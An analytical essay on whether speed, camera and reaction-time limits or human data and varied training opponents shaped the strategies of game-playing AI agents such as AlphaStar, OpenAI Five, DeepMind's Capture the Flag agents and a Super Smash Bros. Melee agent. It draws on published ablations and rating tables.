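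The older programs show that AlphaStar must have had something they lacked, but not that it could have beaten MaNa without its speed. A reasonable strategy with superhuman execution could beat an excellent strategy with human execution, and the January games look more like this than like a contest between players of equal mechanical skill.

A former Grandmaster player who coached StarCraft made a more radical objection in a reply on the LessWrong version of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, arguing that the whole APM debate is misguided. In his view, skill at StarCraft is the ability to decide very quickly which actions to take, and weaker players are slow because they need seconds to choose their next move. He therefore considers AlphaStar's win completely fair, since it chose its actions faster.

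He is probably right that thinking limits most players more than their fingers do. If so, quick thinking is part of the agent's advantage, but that doesn't make it strategy. Working out within a fraction of a second which of 12 Stalkers to pull back takes thought, but a better plan for the game doesn't let an opponent match it. If the limits were meant to make plans decide the outcome, they would have had to restrict fast tactical calculation too, and they did not.

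### What the October 2019 version could still do

DeepMind tightened the limits before it let AlphaStar play on the public European servers in July 2019. Scientific American described the change as an attempt to make the contest fairer after critics objected to the agent's speed and precision. In some of the replays that players released, Korzekwa found peaks of no more than 380 actions per minute, and these occurred outside combat.

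Vinyals and colleagues later published the full distributions for the final agents and for humans in games on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service. The second figure in each cell is the rate that the player exceeded only 0.1% of the time.

| Race | AlphaStar: average / 99.9% / maximum APM | Humans: average / 99.9% / maximum APM |
|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 / 554 / 755 | 260 / 789 / 890 |
| Protoss | 205 / 537 / 621 | 234 / 907 / 1,814 |
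| Zerg | 259 / 823 / 1,192 | 317 / 1,663 / 4,199 |

AlphaStar is below the humans on every measure. The highest human figures probably come from players holding down keys, especially for Zerg, whose players turn many larvae into units at once. AlphaStar's Zerg maximum may have a similar cause, because its actions include an option to repeat a command and its cap doesn't count duplicates.

These distributions largely address the complaint about raw speed, but they don't fully address Korzekwa's, because they combine fights with quiet periods, and he had found that humans reach their peak speeds mostly outside fights. The Nature paper also compares effective actions, which is a better measure, but that comparison doesn't separate fights from quiet periods either.

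The new cap still allows short bursts of very fast play. At one action per game step, AlphaStar could take all 22 actions in about one second, a rate of 1,330 APM, and then wait for four. The redesign left that maximum rate unchanged but shortened the longest possible burst from over two seconds to about one. The agent also chooses when to look at the game next, so it can look often during a fight and rarely at other times without changing its average delay. The recorded peaks suggest that it seldom acted near the maximum rate for long.

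The camera closed more of the gap between what the agent and human players could see. Cloaked enemies now appear in the agent's list of units only if they are inside the camera view, so it can miss Dark Templars elsewhere on the map. When they are on screen, the agent still gets them from the list and doesn't have to spot the shimmer that a human player would look for.

Even with the limits, AlphaStar can select any set of its units anywhere on the map in a single action. A human has to drag a box around them, click on them one by one or assign them to a key in advance. For some commands, AlphaStar can also target places outside the camera view more accurately than a human could. Inside the view it is less accurate, because it has to choose its targets from a 256-by-256 grid that covers the whole map.

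The agent also receives information that humans have to infer or remember, including the armour upgrades of visible enemies, units hidden behind other units, and the time until each weapon can fire again. A player who knows exactly when a Stalker can next shoot can move it between shots without reducing the damage it deals. Exact health values also help a player avoid wasting shots. If a target will die in three hits, a player who knows this can assign three Stalkers to it and send the other nine after something else, while a human going by the health bar might assign six.

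Vinyals and colleagues reply that the agent "does not seem to exploit these extra capabilities", and attribute this to its human prior. This is plausible, because the agent started by imitating people who could not select or target units in these ways, and was penalized throughout training for acting differently from the imitation. But a penalty only discourages unusual actions, and an agent will still use them if they win enough games.

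The evidence offered for the reply is thin. The paper refers to TLO's statement, but he doesn't discuss how the agent selects units or targets places off screen. The reply also comes after the passage on selection and targeting and doesn't mention the weapon timings and other hidden values, which the paper lists separately.

Players who studied the July games noticed one of these differences. Korzekwa writes that Lowko, a Dutch streamer, beat an opponent he later suspected was AlphaStar. One reason for his suspicion was that it never used control groups, the keys that players assign to sets of units. Korzekwa knew of no strong human who plays without them, and the player in other suspected AlphaStar replays didn't use them either. The agent didn't need control groups because it could select units directly. This may not have helped it much, since it may have chosen the same groups a human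 would. DeepMind released the replays of all its online games, so a researcher could count how often AlphaStar gave one order to a scattered set of units that no human could have selected in time.

### The advantages left in Dota and Quake

OpenAI Five's reaction delay did not limit how precisely it could perceive the game. A human player judges by eye whether an enemy is close enough for a spell, and sometimes gets it wrong. The agent had the exact coordinates of every visible hero, so it could learn to stay just outside an enemy's range or to cast at the edge of its own.

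Irpan describes a possible example from a public showcase. A human picked Axe, a hero who can teleport into a group of enemies and force them to attack him. Every time Axe came into range, OpenAI Five immediately cast Hex, a spell that turns its target into a harmless creature for a few seconds, so the human's plan never worked. OpenAI had described the agent's reaction time as 250 milliseconds, within human limits, but Irpan doubts that any human would consistently cast Hex that quickly. The audience's first questions included some about reaction time.

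This is one person's account of one match-up, with no measured times, but it shows why a delay that matches a good human reaction may not produce human-like play. A person might cast Hex that quickly when waiting only for Axe, but probably not in the middle of a crowded fight.

The difference grows when several players have to react together. Suppose that each of five teammates responds in time on nine occasions out of ten. If their responses are independent, all five respond in time on only

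0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59,

or 59% of occasions. OpenAI Five's identical networks can do much better. Disabling spells make this especially valuable, because a team that casts them one after another can keep an enemy helpless for longer, while a team that casts them all at once wastes most of their effect. The shared network doesn't guarantee good timing, however. Two copies that see the same threat might both respond to it at once, and they would have had to learn not to.

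The Capture the Flag agents, by contrast, had a view as restricted as a human's but responded much faster when a new opponent appeared. A tagged carrier drops the flag, so shooting faster directly affects the score.

The low resolution probably reduced this advantage at long range, where an opponent fills only a few pixels, and the fixed turning steps made fine aiming difficult. Neither limit would matter much at short range, so an agent with these abilities should prefer to fight there. A spectator could easily mistake that preference for a tactical idea.

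## The view that human data and varied opponents supplied the strategy

According to a third view, agents learn whatever strategy their training contains, whether in the human games they copy or in the opponents they have to beat, and a speed limit mainly affects how well they carry it out. The limits therefore matter less to how the agents played on this view than on the first two. Vinyals credited the limits when he spoke to reporters, but much of the evidence for this view comes from the Nature paper he wrote with colleagues.

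### Getting through the first bad games

Suppose the agent from the earlier example, which has mastered ground units but not aircraft, wins 50% of its games with ground units. It wins only 20% when it first builds aircraft, but would win 60% after a few thousand games of practice. Learning by trial and error, it would go back to ground units long before then.

A cap on actions gets the agent to practise with aircraft only if it makes practised ground units win less often than unpractised aircraft. Otherwise, the agent needs another reason to keep building aircraft while it is still losing with them. A trainer can give it a large enough reward for building them, then remove the reward once the agent wins enough with aircraft to keep building them without it. AlphaStar's human data worked roughly like this.

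### What AlphaStar took from human players

DeepMind first trained one network for each race to predict what people did in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. It then trained the networks further on 16,000 games that very strong players had won. These agents had never played for a reward, yet they averaged 3,699 on Blizzard's MMR scale, above 84% of ranked humans. Vinyals and colleagues report that the agents could build every unit in the game and varied their play from one game to the next.

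In *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, which discusses the January version, Irpan writes that he hadn't expected imitation to work at all in such a long game. An agent that copies humans makes small errors, which lead it into situations the humans rarely met, where it makes larger ones. With an average error of ε at each of T steps, the total can grow as fast as εT², and a StarCraft game has thousands of steps. Irpan suspects that imitation worked because the recorded games came from players of many skill levels and so already contained plenty of mistakes and recoveries.

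Human games supplied strategy more directly through a summary of each recorded game, called z in the Nature paper. It lists the first 20 buildings and units the player made, in order, and every type of unit, building and upgrade that appeared during the game. For part of the reinforcement learning, DeepMind gave the agent a z from a randomly chosen human game and a bonus for following it. The bonus for the opening depends on edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one list into the other. If the human built a Stargate and then a Void Ray, but the agent built a Robotics Facility and then an Immortal, two entries differ and the agent earns less. Because the bonus doesn't depend on winning, the agent has a reason to practise with aircraft while it is still bad at using them.

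The penalty for acting differently from the imitating agent had a similar effect. If people sometimes open with aircraft, an agent that stops using aircraft altogether is penalized, even in games where it has no z to follow. AlphaStar played without a z against human opponents, so it chose its own openings, but from a repertoire that the bonus and the penalty had preserved.

DeepMind measured how much each use of human data contributed by adding the uses one at a time in a simpler set-up, with one map and only Protoss against Protoss. It rated the resulting agents in Elo points, on a scale where a bot that never acts has 0. A 400-point lead means winning 73% or 84% of games, depending on which of the paper's two formulas one uses.

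| How the agent used human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with z and its bonus as well | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent was far weaker than StarCraft's own "very easy" computer opponent, which is rated 418. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) says reinforcement learning alone reached a high level in StarCraft, and that human demonstrations were needed only to reach Grandmaster. The table contradicts that, at least for a training run of this length.

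In the middle rows, reinforcement learning from a human start gained only 84 points over plain imitation. DeepMind then added a penalty to keep the agent close to what people do, which gained another 380. By comparison, doubling the cap on actions changed the rating by 129 points in the same set-up.

These ratings measure overall strength, though, and an agent that would lose to the "very easy" opponent has hardly learned to run a base. Much of the gap between the top and bottom rows must be ordinary execution that the agent copied from people. The last row gives a cleaner comparison, where using z raised the rating by 140 points, because z specifies only what to build, not how to control it.

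The runs were also short. Each lasted at most 10 billion steps, a little over two days at the speed DeepMind reports, while the full league trained for 44 days. An agent without human data might have become much stronger with more time. The comparison also does not include a count of the plans each agent used, so it is only a guess that the agent without the penalty was weaker because its play had narrowed.

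Even if human data supplied the strategy, physical limits had already shaped it. The people in those 971,000 games played with human speed and precision, and they had little reason to keep using plans that nobody could execute. An agent that has to stay close to their play inherits plans suited to human speed, whatever cap its own interface has.

### Opponents trained to find weaknesses

Copying people gives an agent plans to start from, and its opponents then determine which ones it keeps. An agent that plays only the latest version of itself can cycle between strategies, learning paper to beat its own rock, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again. Irpan calls this one of the traps of self-play and thinks a population of agents can maintain several strategies more easily than a single agent can.

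AlphaStar's league trained twelve agents and regularly saved frozen copies of them, almost 900 players by the end. The three main agents, one for each race, were the ones that later played against humans. They played 35% of their training games in self-play and half against saved players from the whole league. The rest were against past main exploiters and old main agents that they could no longer beat.

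Main agents met difficult opponents most often. If x is an agent's win rate against a saved player, the chance of meeting that player is proportional to

(1 − x)ᵖ,

where p controls how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. With p = 2, a player that the agent beats 90% of the time has a weight of 0.01, and one that it beats 10% of the time has a weight of 0.81. A rare trick that works therefore keeps coming back until the agent can answer it.

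The three main exploiters trained only against the main agents, past and present, so they didn't have to be good all-round players. They could rely on an attack that any other opponent would punish, provided it worked on a main agent. Once an exploiter won more than 70% of its games against each of the three main agents, or ran out of time, DeepMind saved a copy and reset the exploiter to the imitating agent.

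Six league exploiters trained against saved copies of every player in the league to find strategies that none of them could beat. DeepMind reset these exploiters less often, with a 25% probability each time it saved a copy of one.

In the simplified set-up, main agents that trained without exploiters reached 1,540 Elo. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters too raised it to 1,824. DeepMind also compared whole leagues, with each using its best mixture of agents. On this measure, which indicates how hard a league is to exploit, the three versions scored 6%, 35% and 62%.

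Part of that gain may come from familiarity. The opponents DeepMind used for the Elo ratings included 20 early league exploiters from the full training run, so agents that had trained with exploiters had practised against similar players. That makes the result weaker evidence of general strategic skill, but a benefit from familiarity is just what one would expect if varied opponents supplied the strategy.

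Agents trained by self-play alone reached 1,519 Elo, almost as high as the 1,540 of agents that also played saved opponents. But their win rate against the hardest of their own past versions averaged only 46%, compared with 71% for agents trained on the mixture. Adding saved opponents therefore raised Elo only slightly, but the agents forgot much less of what they had learned earlier in training.

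Most of the league's variety was in the exploiters. Vinyals and colleagues count about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles that include at least one exploiter, and about 200 among main agents alone. *AlphaStar: An Evolutionary Computation Perspective* (Arulkumaran, Cully and Togelius, 2019) relates the January version of the league to quality diversity, a kind of search that keeps many different good solutions instead of only the best one.

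The average mix of units that the Protoss agents built also changed over the 44 days, which the Nature paper presents as a sign of "diverse strategic progression". Unlike the main agents, the exploiters, which never played the public, moved rapidly between different armies. An average over many games can't show whether an agent changes its army when its opponent does. *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (2023) reports that AlphaStar often kept to a fixed army when the situation called for another, though it bases this on a few scenes chosen to show the strengths of a rival agent.

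To test the main agents against a range of strategies, DeepMind trained a separate set of opponents on 17 hand-picked ones, such as early aircraft or a cannon rush, in which a Protoss player builds turrets in or beside the enemy's base soon after the game starts. The main agents never trained against these opponents but could beat a steadily growing share of them. One caption in the paper instead describes a growing share of the opponents beating the main agents, but this is probably a mistake, since the chart's label and the main text both contradict it.

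This is the paper's best evidence that the agents could handle varied strategies. The agents had not faced these opponents before, but they had probably encountered the strategies, because the main agents followed build orders from human games for part of their training and human players regularly use cannon rushes and early aircraft. A harder test would have used strategies that were absent from both the human games and the league.

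### OpenAI Five without human games

OpenAI Five copied no recorded games, which seems to count against the importance of human data, but people supplied knowledge in other ways. OpenAI's staff used their own knowledge of Dota to set its rewards. Scripts decided the order in which heroes bought items and learned abilities, and Berner and colleagues thank the Dota guide writer Michael Cohen for "guides and builds". A hero's items determine much of what it can do, so the agent did not make one of the game's main strategic choices.

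OpenAI also varied the self-play training by randomising the heroes in each game, the items they bought and other features. It considered diverse games necessary for coping with the range of strategies that humans use.

OpenAI's difficulties with buybacks show how much an agent's strategy depends on its opponents. A script controlled buybacks until December 2018. When OpenAI first gave the network full control of them at once, it used them worse than the script had. Its opponents were copies of itself, so they misused buybacks too, and the agent began to adapt its whole strategy to games in which everyone used them badly. OpenAI solved this by giving the network control in a slowly growing share of games. The early buybacks that surprised OG were therefore learned behaviour, and without the gradual handover the agent might have learned something quite different.

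Another experiment varied how far ahead the agent's rewards counted. OpenAI measures this as a horizon

H = T / (1 − γ),

where T is the 0.133 seconds between actions and γ is the factor by which a reward loses value with each step of delay. OpenAI took an agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with longer ones. Its win rate against the original agent kept improving up to the longest horizons tried, between 6 and 12 minutes, though by less and less. Nothing about the interface had changed. A gain from counting rewards several minutes away is hard to put down to better aim or faster reactions, so this is fairly good evidence that training choices alone can improve long-term play.

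Irpan suggests that Dota may need less variety among opponents than StarCraft because Dota teams choose their heroes before the game. Each team can see the other's choice, which settles a large part of that side's strategy. A StarCraft player starts without knowing whether the opponent plans an early attack or a slow build-up.

OpenAI Five shows that an agent can learn to play for the long term without copying people. Supporters of the third view can still point to its rewards, scripts and randomised games, but every successful agent had some source of variety in its training, so they risk offering an explanation that would fit any success. The view is testable only if they specify in advance what an agent has and hasn't practised.

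### Reasoning, copying and the strategies in between

orthonormal (2019), in *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, admired the agent as reinforcement learning (RL) but not as a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). The post's author, who used to watch a lot of StarCraft, saw a few solid build orders for each race, executed at Grandmaster level with fantastic unit control, and little sign of creativity or response to the opponent.

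The post attributes this to a lack of causal reasoning. A human can reason that the opponent could respond to X with Y, and so play X′ instead. In the league, some agent has to start playing Y and beat the agents that play X before training replaces those agents with ones that play X′. Training removes dominated strategies one at a time this way, and each removal takes a great many games. Covering as many branches as human players consider could take more computing power than even DeepMind could afford.

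Building placement is the post's best example, because the overall layout matters a lot even though each building matters little by itself. In one game, AlphaStar walled in its own new units with factories. Terran factories can fly, so it could have lifted one out of the way. Instead, it destroyed one and began rebuilding it before the units could get out.

Readers replied that causal reasoning is just another kind of computation, which training could eventually find. They pointed to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess. Its network plays Go at a professional level without searching ahead, including in positions that never arose in training. The counter-argument was that AlphaZero did search ahead during training, so its network also learned from lines of play that were searched but never played. AlphaStar did not search ahead and learned only from games that were actually played.

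The two sides disagree less than they seem to. orthonormal accepts that training could produce an agent that behaves as though it had reasoned, but objects that this takes a very large amount of training. The readers are probably right that nothing rules it out in principle. The amount of training matters more for judging AlphaStar, because an agent that could have learned an answer with a hundred times more training still hasn't learned it.

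The post argues that the league's Zerg agents had settled into early attacks, so the Protoss and Terran agents never practised against a Zerg player who builds for a long game, and were weaker against human Zergs than against other races. DeepMind's results give this claim little support. The final Protoss agent rated higher against Zerg players (6,297) than against Protoss players (6,196). The Terran agent did rate lowest against Zerg (5,971), but its rating against Protoss was almost as low (5,991). Each rating comes from 15 games or fewer, however, so these results can't refute the claim either.

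Liu (2021) examined 90 replays and built a small reproduction of the agent for *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, which raises a different objection. DeepMind used human data in the initial imitation, in the bonus for following z and in the penalty, and Liu objects that the bonus and the penalty both discourage the agent from exploring new tactics. DeepMind's first successful Go program also started from human games, but its successor learned without them and beat it. AlphaStar had no such successor, so it is unclear which strategies reinforcement learning would have found in StarCraft by itself, given enough time.

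If Liu is right, human data both widened and limited the agent's range. The ablation supports the claim that it widened the range, since every added use of human data made the agent stronger. Kelazhur said that the agent had a style entirely its own and attributed this to the league, which suggests that the limit wasn't strict. The journal version of Liu's paper, *Revisiting of AlphaStar*, is more critical and lists scouting, planning, reasoning and changes of tactics among the things the agent lacked.

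Some of Liu's other findings fit poorly with the idea that interface limits mattered little. Excluding camera moves, the final Protoss agent made 124 effective actions per minute, 58% more than its human opponents' 78. Liu also found that many of the agent's decisions depended on accurate control, and thinks it would not have chosen some very aggressive tactics without a near-perfect defence. A plan that came from a human game could therefore change to suit the agent's mechanical abilities.

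Liu's reproduction also shows that an interface can determine whether an agent learns. On the small task of building up a Protoss economy at the start of a game, Liu compared AlphaStar's kind of interface with one in which the agent must select things by their position on the screen, as a person does. The second interface allowed about two billion times as many possible actions, and the agent using it hardly improved with training. The third view can be right only about limits that leave learning possible, as AlphaStar's did.

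### Strong where training had variety

Let D(σ) be the share of training games in which the opponent used strategy σ. An agent π that trains to win maximises

J(π) = Σ D(σ) · P(π beats σ),

with the sum running over all strategies. One that never came up has D(σ) = 0, so the agent loses nothing in training by having no answer to it. It may happen to cope anyway, because a skill learned against one strategy often works against another, but nothing in training ensures that it will.

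A speed limit changes P, the chance of beating each strategy. If it leaves D alone, an agent should have the same blind spots under a tight cap as under a loose one. It should respond sensibly to openings that were common in the human games or that exploiters used against it, and badly to others, even slow, simple ones. Researchers could check this by sorting an agent's games by how often the opponent's opening appears in the public human replays that DeepMind used. On this view, the win rate should fall as openings become rarer, even among opponents with the same rating.

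The weak point is the assumption that a limit leaves D unchanged. A cap also restricts the agent's training opponents, which changes the strategies they use. In February 2019, before DeepMind tightened the limits, Irpan suspected that AlphaStar's existing strategies would falter under a tighter cap, but that a population of agents would find others that worked, given enough time. If he was right, varied opponents make it possible for agents to replace strategies that the limit has made useless.

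Human data makes such a shift smaller because the build orders in z do not change with the cap. The third view is therefore most plausible for AlphaStar's openings and choice of units, which z covers directly. It is less plausible for decisions during a fight, such as when to retreat, because only the penalty kept the agent near human play there, and the agent's own speed affected which decisions would work.

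## What happened when limits were tightened or loosened

An experimenter can compare the three views directly by changing one limit and keeping everything else the same. Few teams had done this by 2020, when DeepMind's David Choi noted that researchers had rarely studied interfaces for their own sake and mostly described them to show that a particular agent was fair. DeepMind varied the limits on its StarCraft and Quake agents, and a smaller group that began at MIT did so in the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee.

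### Two ways to change a limit

DeepMind could test how much AlphaStar depends on its cap of 22 actions per five seconds in two ways. It could halve the cap for the finished agent. The agent would keep using plans it learned under the original cap, and some would fail because it ran out of actions in the middle of a fight. Or DeepMind could train a new agent under the halved cap. That agent could never control three groups of Stalkers at once, so training would push it towards some other way of winning.

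Let R(a, b) be the rating of an agent that trained under cap a and plays under cap b, with both caps given as percentages of the usual one. Halving the cap of a finished agent costs

R(100, 100) − R(100, 50),

while training under the halved cap costs

R(100, 100) − R(50, 50).

The first difference measures how much the agent's existing play relies on the extra actions, and the second measures how much losing them hurts performance after an agent has had time to adjust. Subtracting the second from the first gives R(50, 50) − R(100, 50), the benefit of having practised under the tighter cap. Supporters' argument for the limits is about this benefit, but an agent might get it from better plans or just from wasting fewer clicks.

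### AlphaStar under seven caps

Vinyals and colleagues trained separate agents under seven caps on actions, ranging from no actions allowed to no cap. They used the same one-map, Protoss-only set-up as in their human-data comparison, again with at most 10 billion training steps and no exploiters. Each agent played half its training games against itself and half against saved versions of itself.

They then rated every agent over 11,000 full games against a fixed set of test opponents. The opponents were agents trained on 17 hand-picked strategies, plus the first 20 main agents and first 20 league exploiters that the full league produced for Protoss.

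| Cap, relative to AlphaStar's | Actions allowed in 5 seconds | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | about 2 | 1,145 |
| 25% | 5 or 6 | 1,419 |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 |
| No cap | unlimited | 1,392 |

Halving the cap changed the agent's rating by only 4 points, which could be chance, since a rating based on 11,000 games can vary by 5 or 10 points by chance alone. Cutting the cap to a quarter lowered the rating by 121 points. By the paper's two formulas, the agent with the full cap would win about 58% or 62% of games against the agent with a quarter of it.

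The agent limited to a tenth of the usual actions could give roughly one order every two seconds, yet it rated 542 points above StarCraft's built-in "elite" opponent and 209 points above the agent that had only imitated humans. Much of what reinforcement learning added did not require many commands.

Loosening the cap also made the agents weaker. They lost 129 points when the cap was doubled and 148 when it was removed, about as much as when it was cut to a quarter.

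This is odd, because nothing forces an agent to use its extra actions. If Π₁₀₀ is the set of all ways to play under the usual cap and Π₂₀₀ the set under the doubled one, then Π₂₀₀ contains everything in Π₁₀₀. Against any fixed set of opponents, therefore,

max J over Π₂₀₀ ≥ max J over Π₁₀₀.

With perfect training, a looser cap could never lower the rating, because every way of playing allowed under the usual cap would still be allowed. The agents with looser caps must have failed to find ways of playing that the agent with the usual cap found.

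Vinyals and colleagues call the result unexpected. They conjecture in a figure caption that an agent with more actions may put its effort into perfecting unit control at the expense of learning a variety of strategies. The comparison includes only ratings, not how many different armies the agents built under each cap, how often they scouted, or how they divided their actions between fighting and the economy.

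### What each view can take from the ratings

Even so, this is the best experimental result for supporters of the limits. TLO's memory of better play after the restrictions could reflect any of the changes DeepMind made during 2019, whereas in this experiment only the cap changed. The doubled cap allows 44 actions in five seconds, close to the 50 allowed to the January agents, although the two caps treat repeated commands differently. If those agents relied on a single unit and one perfect attack, as TLO remembered, an agent with similar freedom might well fall behind a more restricted one.

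But supporters of the view that limits teach strategy need evidence that the faster agents had narrower plans, and ratings don't measure that. They also have to explain why ratings were flat between 50% and 100% of the limit. If having fewer actions teaches strategy, agents capped at 11 should have learned more of it than agents capped at 22. Perhaps they did, and their better plans exactly offset the lost mechanics. It seems simpler to suppose that the extra 11 actions helped little.

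DeepMind's conjecture implies that agents allowed to act faster use their training to learn to exploit that speed. This is compatible with the criticism that the limits only moved the mechanical advantage, because an agent under the usual cap might likewise learn to exploit its precision and timing, which none of the seven settings restricted. The ratings are evidence against a simpler criticism, that the later AlphaStar needed a high rate of commands to be strong, since it would have been just as strong with half as many, at least against other agents.

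People who credit AlphaStar's ability to its training can point to how little the cap mattered. Results for every setting from 25% upwards fell within a 148-point range, while removing the human data lowered performance by 1,391 points. The comparison is uneven because an agent without human data also lacks basic skills, but it suggests that the cap was not the main source of AlphaStar's ability.

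### Other reasons why faster agents might do worse

DeepMind limited training by the number of steps, and a fast agent may use more steps in each game. If an agent looks at the game every 370 milliseconds, as AlphaStar did on average, a ten-minute game takes about 1,600 steps, so 10 billion steps cover about six million games. An agent that acts twice as often would play only three million. It would have seen half as many openings and results when DeepMind measured it, and might have caught up with more training.

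An agent that takes more actions would also learn less from each result, because reinforcement learning has to work out which actions contributed to a win, and this gets harder as the number of actions grows. Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018), in *At Human Speed*, suggest that a reinforcement-learning agent able to choose not to act might learn more effectively for this reason. A cap on actions could help StarCraft agents in the same way. The capped agent would then be stronger because its learning problem was easier, and its strategy might be no more varied.

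The human prior also ties all these agents to habits that people formed at human speed. An agent with no cap gains nothing from its extra speed if it keeps to those habits, and is penalised if it departs from them. An agent limited to two actions in five seconds can't play as the humans did. Both effects favour a cap near human speed, so a peak there may partly reflect the agents' starting point in human play.

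A separate test supports this reading. Vinyals and colleagues had the imitation-only agent play against itself under various caps and found that the usual cap did not affect its performance. Even without a cap, then, it would probably have seldom taken more than 22 actions in five seconds. The agents with a 100% cap, a 200% cap and no cap must have started reinforcement learning with much the same behaviour, which diverged only as they trained. That fits DeepMind's conjecture, since the faster agents had to learn to use their extra actions, but it fits the explanations based on slower learning equally well.

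This is also the only case in which Vinyals and colleagues capped a StarCraft agent after training. They did not test the agent trained without a cap under the usual cap, which would have shown how much it relied on speed.

The choice of opponents may have mattered too. The test agents came from training under AlphaStar's usual cap, but each agent in this experiment practised only against itself and its past versions, under its own cap. The agent without a cap had therefore learned to beat very fast opponents and was then tested against slower ones, which may call for different plans. This can't be the whole explanation, because the agent with half the usual cap trained against slower opponents than it faced in the test, and its performance didn't drop.

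Vinyals and colleagues give one rating for each cap and don't report how much it would vary if they repeated the training. Two training runs of the same program can produce agents that play differently. However, the two loosest caps produced similar ratings, which makes bad luck in a single run a less likely explanation.

None of these alternatives rules out the conjecture, and several could be true together. But because of them, the experiment doesn't prove that the cap taught AlphaStar strategy. No human played against these agents, so we can't tell from the ratings whether people would have found the fastest agent easier or harder to beat.

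### The camera

DeepMind's test of the camera is less informative about strategy because it used agents that had only imitated humans. Such an agent beat the built-in elite opponent in 87% of games with a camera and 96% without one.

Seeing the whole map helped the imitating agent about as much as DeepMind's additional training on 16,000 games that very strong players had won. In Protoss mirror matches, each change raised the agent's win rate against the same opponent from 87% to 96%.

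This result shows only that the game is harder with a camera. It can't show whether the camera encourages an agent to plan, because an imitator doesn't change its plans to win. DeepMind's earlier comparison used reinforcement learning, and the camera agent ended up almost as strong as the one that saw the whole map. The camera therefore probably weakens an agent less once it has had time to practise. In both cases DeepMind published only the agents' strength, so the effect of an "economy of attention" on their plans remains unmeasured.

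### Spoiling the aim of the Quake agents

Neither StarCraft experiment reduced the agent's precision, the advantage that critics most often say the limits left in place. Jaderberg and colleagues did reduce it in Capture the Flag. Their agents landed 80% of their attempted tags, compared with 48% for humans. The agents also tagged newly visible opponents at close range faster, after 233 milliseconds on average, compared with 627 for humans. Humans did better only at long range. They made 17% of their tags from more than five map units away, compared with 0.5% for the agents.

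The experimenters randomly discarded some of the trained agents' shots. They didn't retrain the agents afterwards, so the agents couldn't adapt by, say, avoiding fights. The opponents were scripted bots at the third of five skill levels. At 80% accuracy, the agents won essentially every game. At 40%, which was lower than the humans' accuracy, they still won about 90%.

This is roughly what one would expect of agents that don't depend on their aim. If accurate shooting had been making up for poor decisions, the win rate should have fallen much further. In a version of the game with no opponents, where two teammates just fetch flags, the agents collected an average of 37 flags per match, while the scripted bots collected 14. Good shooting can't explain that gap, though efficient movement might explain some of it.

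There are two reasons for caution. The unimpaired agents beat the bots every time, and an agent can lose a lot of skill before it starts losing games to opponents that weak. Jaderberg and colleagues also report that, at human accuracy, the agents beat these bots more often than humans did, but by a similar average margin of flags. A team whose results vary less can win more games with the same average margin, so the agents may have been more consistent than the humans without being much better at the game.

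The experimenters used the same method to study reaction time, because an agent that loses some of its shots takes longer on average to hit anyone. Average times of up to 375 milliseconds had no effect on the win rate. At 448 milliseconds, still faster than the human average of 627, the win rate dropped to 85%.

However, discarding shots is a poor imitation of slow reactions. It delays only the successful shot, so the agent still sees an opponent immediately, turns towards them, and can dodge or run for cover at full speed. Discarding shots also lowers accuracy, so the experiment can't separate the effect of slower tags from that of missed ones.

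DeepMind later ran a better test by training new agents that saw everything in the game 267 milliseconds late. These agents could adapt to the delay, and they played against people. Strong human players won only 21% of the time.

If the full delay was added to the earlier agents' average of 258 milliseconds before an attempted tag, the new agents would have taken about 525 milliseconds, close to the human average of 559. They may have offset some of the delay by anticipating where opponents would appear. Either way, the agents did not need fast reactions to beat these players.

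The new agents still had no limit on accuracy, and DeepMind's account of the result doesn't describe a change in tactics. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that the agents had strengths besides reaction speed, but little evidence that the delay gave them those strengths.

### Human reaction times in a fighting game

Reaction speed matters more in Super Smash Bros. Melee than in any of the other games. In the usual tournament format, two players each try to knock the other's character off a small stage. The game runs at 60 frames per second, so a frame lasts about 17 milliseconds.

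In *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee*, Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017) used self-play to train an agent that responded within two frames, or 33 milliseconds. It scored more knock-outs than it conceded against each of ten ranked professionals. The main criticism was its inhuman speed, but its character, Captain Falcon, gains less than most from quick reactions because many of his attacks take about a quarter of a second before they can hurt an opponent.

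When the researchers delayed the agent's actions by two or four frames, it could still learn to play fairly well, but its performance fell sharply at around six to ten frames. They suspected that slower reactions were only part of the reason, because a delay also puts more time between an action and its reward, which makes it harder to learn which actions were good.

In "At Human Speed", the 2018 follow-up, Firoiu and colleagues studied this problem by placing each action the agent chose in a queue and carrying it out a set number of steps later. They first tested a standard learning method on six Atari games, with delays of up to 333 milliseconds. Longer delays led to much lower scores, though the results on Ms. Pacman were slightly mixed. In Smash, agents trained against the game's own computer opponent also learned more slowly and ended up weaker as the delay grew.

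When the agent chooses an action, it can't observe the situation in which that action will take effect. By then, its character might be stunned or in the middle of a jump. To choose well, the agent has to account for every action already in the queue. With A possible actions and d actions in the queue, there are Aᵈ possible queues. The 2017 interface allowed 54 actions, so there were more than a trillion possible queues of seven.

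Humans have slow reactions too, and cope partly by anticipating. The researchers gave their agent a similar ability by training a second network to predict the next state of the game from the current state and an action. Starting from the last state it has seen, the agent runs this network through each action in the queue:

predicted state i + 1 = P(predicted state i, queued action i).

After d predictions, it has an estimate of the situation in which its next action will happen, and chooses the action for that situation.

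Three agents, each with a four-step delay, then trained against one another. One predicted all four steps, one predicted only two, and one made no predictions. The agent that predicted all four won by a wide margin.

The researchers also arranged games against Professor Pro, the top player in the UK and 41st in the world.

| Delay | Prediction | Training | Result against Professor Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
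| 200 ms | None | 7 days | 0 wins, 6 losses |
| 200 ms | Full | 3 days | 3 wins, 5 losses |
| 233 ms | Full | 10 days | 2 wins, 5 losses |

These samples are too small to show much on their own. If the two agents with a 200-millisecond delay were equally good, the predicting agent would still get all three wins about 15% of the time. The games between agents are stronger evidence that prediction helped.

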